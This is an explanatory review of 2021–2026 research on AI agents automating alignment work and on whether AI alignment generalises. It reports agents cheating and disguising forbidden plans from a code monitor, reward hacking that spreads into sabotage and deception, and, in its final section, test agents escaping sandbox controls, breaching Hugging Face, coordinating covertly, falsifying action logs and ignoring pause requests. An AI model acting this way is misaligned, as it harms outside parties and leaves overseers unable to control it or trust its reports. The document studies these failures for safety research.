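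Four agents first surveyed existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about thirty minutes on one chip and received a score. They could read each other's results and reuse code. The rules barred them from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions, and an AI monitor read their code to enforce these rules.

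On each of three to five tests, a method closes some fraction of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance, and its score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 50%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 27%. One that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero, so an agent can't do well by concentrating on the easiest test. A method also fails if it makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

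For all ten failures, the top method improved on the original model in another test the agents never saw. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always helped when another AI probed the model over several turns of conversation. The agents did no better when the researchers gave them a human idea to start from.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Unlike the agents, however, the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and the test had random errors of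 about three points, the luckiest method would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The agents' work as a whole is an explicit search, in which they generate methods, an evaluator scores them and a leaderboard ranks them. People built this search and decided what counted as success. Most of the methods were familiar. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on preferred and rejected answers. This fits the suggestion that much research applies associations learned from others, with many attempts making up for a lack of new ideas.

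The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. They mostly resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent more strongly driven to raise its score might do more damage.

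In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what alignment researchers would want from an AI helping to align its successor. But it is weaker evidence than the hidden tests, because the early version had already received some alignment training and Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit.

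### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents two research questions that no automatic test could grade. Each came from a different unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

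The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the persona project, the agent set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and then argued that no method of that kind could work, which the grader called "a huge leap". Other AIs reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end.

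Soares had predicted something like this for a network that knows only a researcher's habits. These agents had the habits of good research, including honest reporting of negative results, but they couldn't judge when a project was failing and what to try instead. That judgement requires comparing the current plan with other possible ones, so this is some evidence that open-ended research needs planning. Their failure could also come from a lack of research taste, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause.

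The sample is tiny. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome, but developers have released stronger models since.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described its progress towards automating research, and in September 2026 it said it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition of such an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that people decide what to do and agents do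 bounded pieces of the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

OpenAI's claim is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, because under the definition people choose the questions. Christiano expected roughly this division of labour. OpenAI aims to have a more independent "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

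### What a score can stand in for

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. He calls the kind that is easiest to evaluate "number-go-up", where people only check whether a measurement improved. The study by Chen and colleagues is of this kind. In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues used are of this second kind. In "conceptual research", people can't rely on experiments or formal proofs and mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates.

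Alignment research includes all three kinds. Researchers can count how often a model lies on a test, but whether an AI that behaves well on such tests would still do so if it were able to take control is partly a conceptual question. Carlsmith doesn't think success at measurable research can replace judgement on this question. He hopes to start with measurable research, having automated researchers do a huge amount of experimental work on better ways to evaluate AI, including ways to predict how an AI will behave on tasks nobody can grade. He is unsure how far AI assistance can extend human judgement. He finds it hard to imagine, for example, that it would let average online crowd workers evaluate new work in string theory.

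A commenter on the essay objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals and found very different numbers. Scientists have to work out what each experiment measured before they can use such numbers. Carlsmith agreed that results need interpretation, but replied that scientists can run another experiment. But for some alignment questions, the decisive experiment would be to build the dangerous AI.

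Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating alignment research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. What they call fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people misjudge them systematically. AIs could then produce a convincing safety case with a mistake that neither they nor the people checking it notice. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from not finding a solution, where developers would at least know they had failed.

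Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how far a score can be trusted. Their agents' improvements carried over to other tests when the agents optimised several different tests, but not when they optimised only one. A set of scores can therefore be a fairly good measure of a failure that people know how to test in several ways. The study can't show whether this holds for failures that nobody has thought to test, or for those that appear only after an agent has worked for days, where each attempt would take far longer than thirty minutes.

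Carlsmith also has an argument about the useful range of ability that Soares and Christiano disagreed over. He expects that an AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. So for at least some time before a loss of control, somebody would probably have an AI that could do this research. But the range could still be of little use, because a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers to gain power, might withhold good research or sabotage it. The argument also doesn't show how long the period would last.

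### How long an AI keeps to its task

Ngo had suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of its aim over a week or a month. The best-known evidence about longer tasks comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and works out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

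| Model | Release or test date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could do a week's work.

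Even an accurate horizon would be only indirect evidence about Ngo's forecast. It measures how long a task takes a person, and an AI may finish the same task in a fraction of that time, without pursuing an aim for long. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a 16-hour horizon would imply an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour working week and about a 0.1% chance of completing a 160-hour month. Real agents may do better because they can notice and repair some mistakes.

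Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to what Ngo described. Over six days, their agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. One never used the best reviewing tool it had been given, and both went over the page limit. The researchers attribute this to agents losing information when software condenses their earlier text to make room for more. A software fault also forced fourteen restarts in one project and five in the other, which made the agents lose more of their context. The failures were similar in both projects, though, so the restarts probably don't explain most of them.

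The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem. Each attempt began as a fresh session in which the agent read its instructions, notes on its earlier attempts and the shared leaderboard. In one trial, twelve agents worked this way for a week and improved a larger model. They kept to their aim because the surrounding software restated it at the start of every session. Ngo seems to have been right that an AI can be very capable over hours and still lose track of its goal over days. But developers can compensate for much of this weakness with notes and reminders, at least when the goal is a score, so it offers less protection than he hoped.

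### A scientist without goals

All the AI systems described so far are agents that run their own experiments and react to the results. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has proposed the leading alternative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change anything. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

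For a question *q* and data *D*, the ideal answer *a* has the probability

P(*a* | *q*, *D*) = Σ P(*a* | *q*, *T*) P(*T* | *D*),

where the sum runs over all the theories *T*. Each theory's answer counts in proportion to how probable the data make that theory. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and they put the chance that an experiment will cause serious harm at 1%, 2% and 90%. Someone who trusted only the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 1%, but the weighted average is about 10%.

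A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for another AI. Before the other AI acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI for research, including on how to build safer AI. The data and the question determine the right answer, so the system should have no freedom to choose answers for their effect on people. It should also treat a statement in its training data as something a person wrote, which may be false, so that it doesn't simply imitate people and their goals.

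No computer can add up every possible theory, so a network would have to learn to approximate the sum. This is amortised inference in Millidge's terms, so Hubinger's worry about learned optimisers applies. Bengio's design doesn't need a network with an objective of its own, but gradient descent could still find one.

Yudkowsky's objections to Karnofsky's tool also apply. People may not understand the theories, and they would have to define harm in a way that the system could connect to those theories. Someone could also make the system part of an agent by carrying out whichever actions it rated most likely to achieve a goal. If Gwern is right about competition, many developers would choose agents anyway.

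The guardrail partly addresses the last of these points, since a developer could use it with an agent and lose less of the agent's usefulness. The guardrail would still have to recognise dangerous actions by a more capable AI, which could be as hard as planning them. The 2025 paper sets out a research programme but reports no working Scientist AI, so it does not show how much useful research a system without goals can do. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop the design.

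Even a successful Scientist AI would only answer questions, and people would still have to use its answers to stop others from building a dangerous AI. Nobody has publicly attempted a pivotal act with any kind of AI, so Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists has never been directly tested.

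## Experiments and incidents on whether alignment carries over, 2021–2026

Researchers have done much more to test whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. They began with video games, where they could change one detail of a level and see whether the agent lost its skill, its goal or both.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

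This is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. CoinRun is the clearest example because the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted and then changed only the coin's position, so neither a badly chosen reward nor a loss of skill can explain the result. The experiment is nearly the same as one that Hubinger and colleagues imagined in 2019, set in a maze with red doors.

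Someone who only counted coins might have missed the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, the agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, probably because the coin often lay in its path. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent was a small network with no memory that saw one image of the screen at a time. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate a learned optimiser, and one of their tests suggests that the agent didn't contain one. One part of the network chose the moves, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. A planner that used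 the critic to score the results of its moves would have stopped at the wall. A rule such as "keep right and jump over whatever is in the way" fits the behaviour better.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation allows for such rules because it considers only behaviour. It compares the average probability of a path among agents that each pursue some goal with its average probability among simple devices that react to whatever is in front of them. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and its path is more probable among the goal-pursuing agents. In a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability that a direct path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, but only 7% for a path that mostly wandered. The driver's rule for reading turns from a binary number would presumably also count as goal-directed, although it compares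 no routes.

CoinRun is therefore good evidence about generalisation but almost no evidence about planning. An agent that planned might keep a mistaken goal and pursue it more effectively, or it might notice that something had changed.

The problem was also fairly easy to fix. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in new levels. So the original agent, like the one in the imaginary maze, may never have had the intended goal. Developers can correct this if they can think of which goals the training levels failed to distinguish and build examples that separate them, but they can't safely build an example that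 gives an AI a real opportunity to take control.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Training a language model on a narrow task can also have unintended effects on its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed misaligned preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

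The educational version is the most informative comparison because the code was insecure in both cases, so whatever spread must have depended partly on the code's purpose. A programmer who quietly gives a customer unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing the same code for a security lesson doesn't suggest that.

This result makes it hard to think of an AI's dispositions as separate reflexes that each apply only to situations like those in training. It also complicates the slogan that capabilities generalise further than alignment, because a bad disposition generalised very widely. The experiment isn't evidence about planning, because a model can give malicious advice without working out its consequences.

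Emergent misalignment may be less common than the first results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes Schreiber and Goldstein's attempt to reproduce it in 12 open models. Only two became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. If size is what matters, the effect may become more common as developers build larger models.

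Researchers disagree about why the misconduct spreads. One explanation is that a model learns from human writing to represent many kinds of character, and that training on insecure code activates an untrustworthy one. In support, Wang and colleagues found features inside a model that predict emergent misalignment and that researchers can use to increase or reduce it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that the new training erodes the model's earlier alignment.

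These explanations have different implications for safety. If a model's behaviour depends on the character it has adopted, training it to be honest in a few settings might make it honest in many. If alignment is a thin layer over other behaviour, developers may damage it whenever they train the model for something else. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. Erosion alone doesn't obviously explain this difference. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have tested the explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

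### When cheating spreads

Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples deliberately. Models can also learn bad behaviour by accident if they are rewarded for cheating. Such cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by making a program pass its tests without making it work.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether reward hacking leads to other misconduct. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to cheat could also become deceptive and commit sabotage, although nobody had trained them to do either. Strict instructions not to cheat made the other misconduct more likely.

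This counterintuitive result can be explained in the same way as the educational code. A model rewarded for cheating when its instructions forbid it learns to break rules, whereas a model whose instructions allow cheating can learn the same trick without learning to disobey. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, an online essay, argues that the model infers a role from its training, and that simple damage to its weights would not explain why changing the instructions makes such a difference. The essay also cites a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, later produced fantasies about establishing dictatorships.

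Permitting the cheating is called inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested it independently. Misalignment rose clearly around the time a model began to cheat, and it did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat. Inoculated models cheated but scored about as well on the alignment tests as models that had never cheated.

The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief, expressing it when asked directly, holding to it in debate and describing its own cheating more favourably. But learning to cheat still made the model misaligned. Millidge had argued that models learn human values easily from text. This experiment suggests that a model can learn to state a principle without that principle governing how training changes its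 behaviour.

Inoculation can contain the effects of cheating, but developers still have to deal with the cheating itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that researchers can still elicit misconduct from inoculated models. In other settings, the method made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request. These experiments concern how the lessons of training generalise. Sabotage may sometimes require planning, but the spread of misconduct doesn't show that the model planned it.

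### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A misaligned AI is more dangerous if it keeps pursuing the same wrong aim than if its mistakes point in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. If an archer's arrows all land 3 cm to the left, the squared error is 9, all from bias. If they land 3 cm to the left or right equally often, the squared error is still 9, but all from variance. If they land 1 cm or 5 cm to the left equally often, bias contributes 9 and variance 4. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 4/13, or 31%, in the last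 case.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but it also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although this last trend was noisy.

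Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Several readers thought the evidence did not support such a broad conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* says that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that guesses at random on hard chemistry questions is incoherent in the technical sense, but this reveals little about whether it has goals. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the experiments are compatible with other conclusions, for instance that long reasoning might be a symptom of an attempt that has already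 gone wrong.

A critic also objected that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true wherever the scheming affects the result. But a scheming AI has little reason to answer chemistry questions wrongly, so finding mostly variance on such questions is weak evidence that it isn't scheming.

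In an experiment that bears more directly on planning, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Soares predicts nearly the reverse for advanced AI, that it will become skilled before it acquires the right goal. But every training example came from a program with the same objective, so the data lacked the ambiguity about goals that leads Soares to expect AI to learn the wrong one.

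Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks had no seriously mistaken rewards. If developers reward the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error will shrink. Their forecast of accidents therefore depends on developers choosing good rewards, and the experiments on reward hacking show that rewards can easily go wrong.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

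Developers might prevent some of these problems by training a model on text about well-behaved AIs before they train it to act. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AIs that turn against people, which might lead them to behave that way. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on invented documents about AIs that behave well or badly. On multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the models trained on documents about good behaviour chose the aligned answer about 75% of the time, and the others about 60%.

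OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's initial training on text and its later reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the aligned action and another on the same number about AIs that misbehaved, while a third skipped this stage. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training, which might have hidden the differences between them.

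| Test | Good examples compared with bad | Compared with no midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Good examples led to better answers | The untreated model came in between |
| Seven tests of behaviour in conversation | Similar on five, with one clear difference in each direction | Both kinds of document led to equal or better behaviour |
| Tasks for agents, including impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

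The intended effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. Even examples of misbehaving AIs seemed to improve behaviour in conversation, perhaps because any discussion of alignment makes a model more sensitive to the subject. In one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model given these examples did better than the model given good ones.

This result weakens the hope that a model will learn good values from text and then apply them everywhere. OpenAI calls it preliminary. The documents were all of one kind, there may have been too few of them, and adding them earlier in training might work better. However, such documents don't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that Tice and colleagues trained models on four mixtures of text, and all four still became misaligned after narrow training.

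### Where good behaviour does carry over

OpenAI's experiment also produced one of the more encouraging results of 2026. As the models trained on mathematics and code, their behaviour improved on every conversational test except one, which measured willingness to blackmail. OpenAI was not training them to behave well at this stage. Better reasoning may have helped them understand what honest or considerate behaviour required. It may also have helped them recognise when they were being tested, a possibility OpenAI says future work on midtraining should check.

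Training on good examples can also repair some damage. Wang and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment with examples from unrelated subjects, although they acknowledged that this may only suppress the misconduct. In 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers found training methods that improved behaviour on tests the researchers had never seen. Good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can therefore extend well beyond the examples used to teach it.

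These results fit Millidge's optimism better than they fit a simple reading of the slogan. But most of the tests involve a single answer or a short conversation, so they are weak evidence about the long, unsupervised projects that worry Soares and Byrnes.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence about long projects comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards switched off. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from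 an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

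METR concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. The earlier explanation, which Fortune (2026) gave in July, was that they were looking for answers to their tasks. Many already had a way to work out their flags, but believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. For many of them, that weakness could not be used to retrieve the flag, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so they could have passed by submitting the flags, without spending days trying to deceive the scorer.

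The agents organised much of this work themselves. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent divided the problem into several approaches, assigned work to hundreds of others and tried to prevent duplicated effort. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Others developed ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and these entries all appeared to be small tests.

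This is planning in the ordinary sense, and people can read much of it in the agents' messages and written reasoning. The agents considered different approaches, predicted obstacles and changed their plans when something failed. They also sought access and information that might be useful later, which are instrumental subgoals of the kind Soares and Karnofsky discussed. The chess program that drugs its opponent was a thought experiment, but these agents attacked an unrelated company to get a score in an artificial test.

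The agents coordinated poorly. They interfered with one another's work, ignored requests to pause and accepted goals from other agents too readily. Proponents of the "hot mess" account can cite this confusion and the mistaken belief about the scorer. But despite these inconsistencies, hundreds of agents pursued roughly the same unwanted aim for days.

It is less clear that their alignment failed to generalise, because training may have taught them some of the misconduct. OpenAI found that training had rewarded sophisticated cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the experimental model. The unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI thinks it began when agents that had learned to work together on authorised projects did the same on tasks they were supposed to do alone. On this account, cheating and cooperation generalised well, but respect for the limits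 on them did not. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had begun more than two months earlier.

The test itself also encouraged the agents. Its tasks involved attacking software, and its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of them may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some had enough budget to continue for days. An agent that had no realistic way to solve its task had plenty of time to look for another way to succeed. This explains why the trouble started there, but an aligned agent would have reported that its task was impossible.

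Many agents also seemed to know that they were doing something wrong. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but went on to consider its goal. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time joined in. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help other agents, and some may have taken other agents' messages as instructions. The agents could recognise a limit without treating it as a reason to stop, much as the model in the earlier experiment learned a belief that did not protect it.

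Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. An online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. If one agent could apply the right principle in such an unusual situation, the principle was available to the model, even though the model usually did not act on it.

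METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They did not study whether the agents would have done anything worse or how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation that training rewarded the cheating comes from OpenAI alone. Researchers could test that explanation by training similar models with and without those rewards, giving both the same impossible tasks and comparing how many agents go beyond their instructions.
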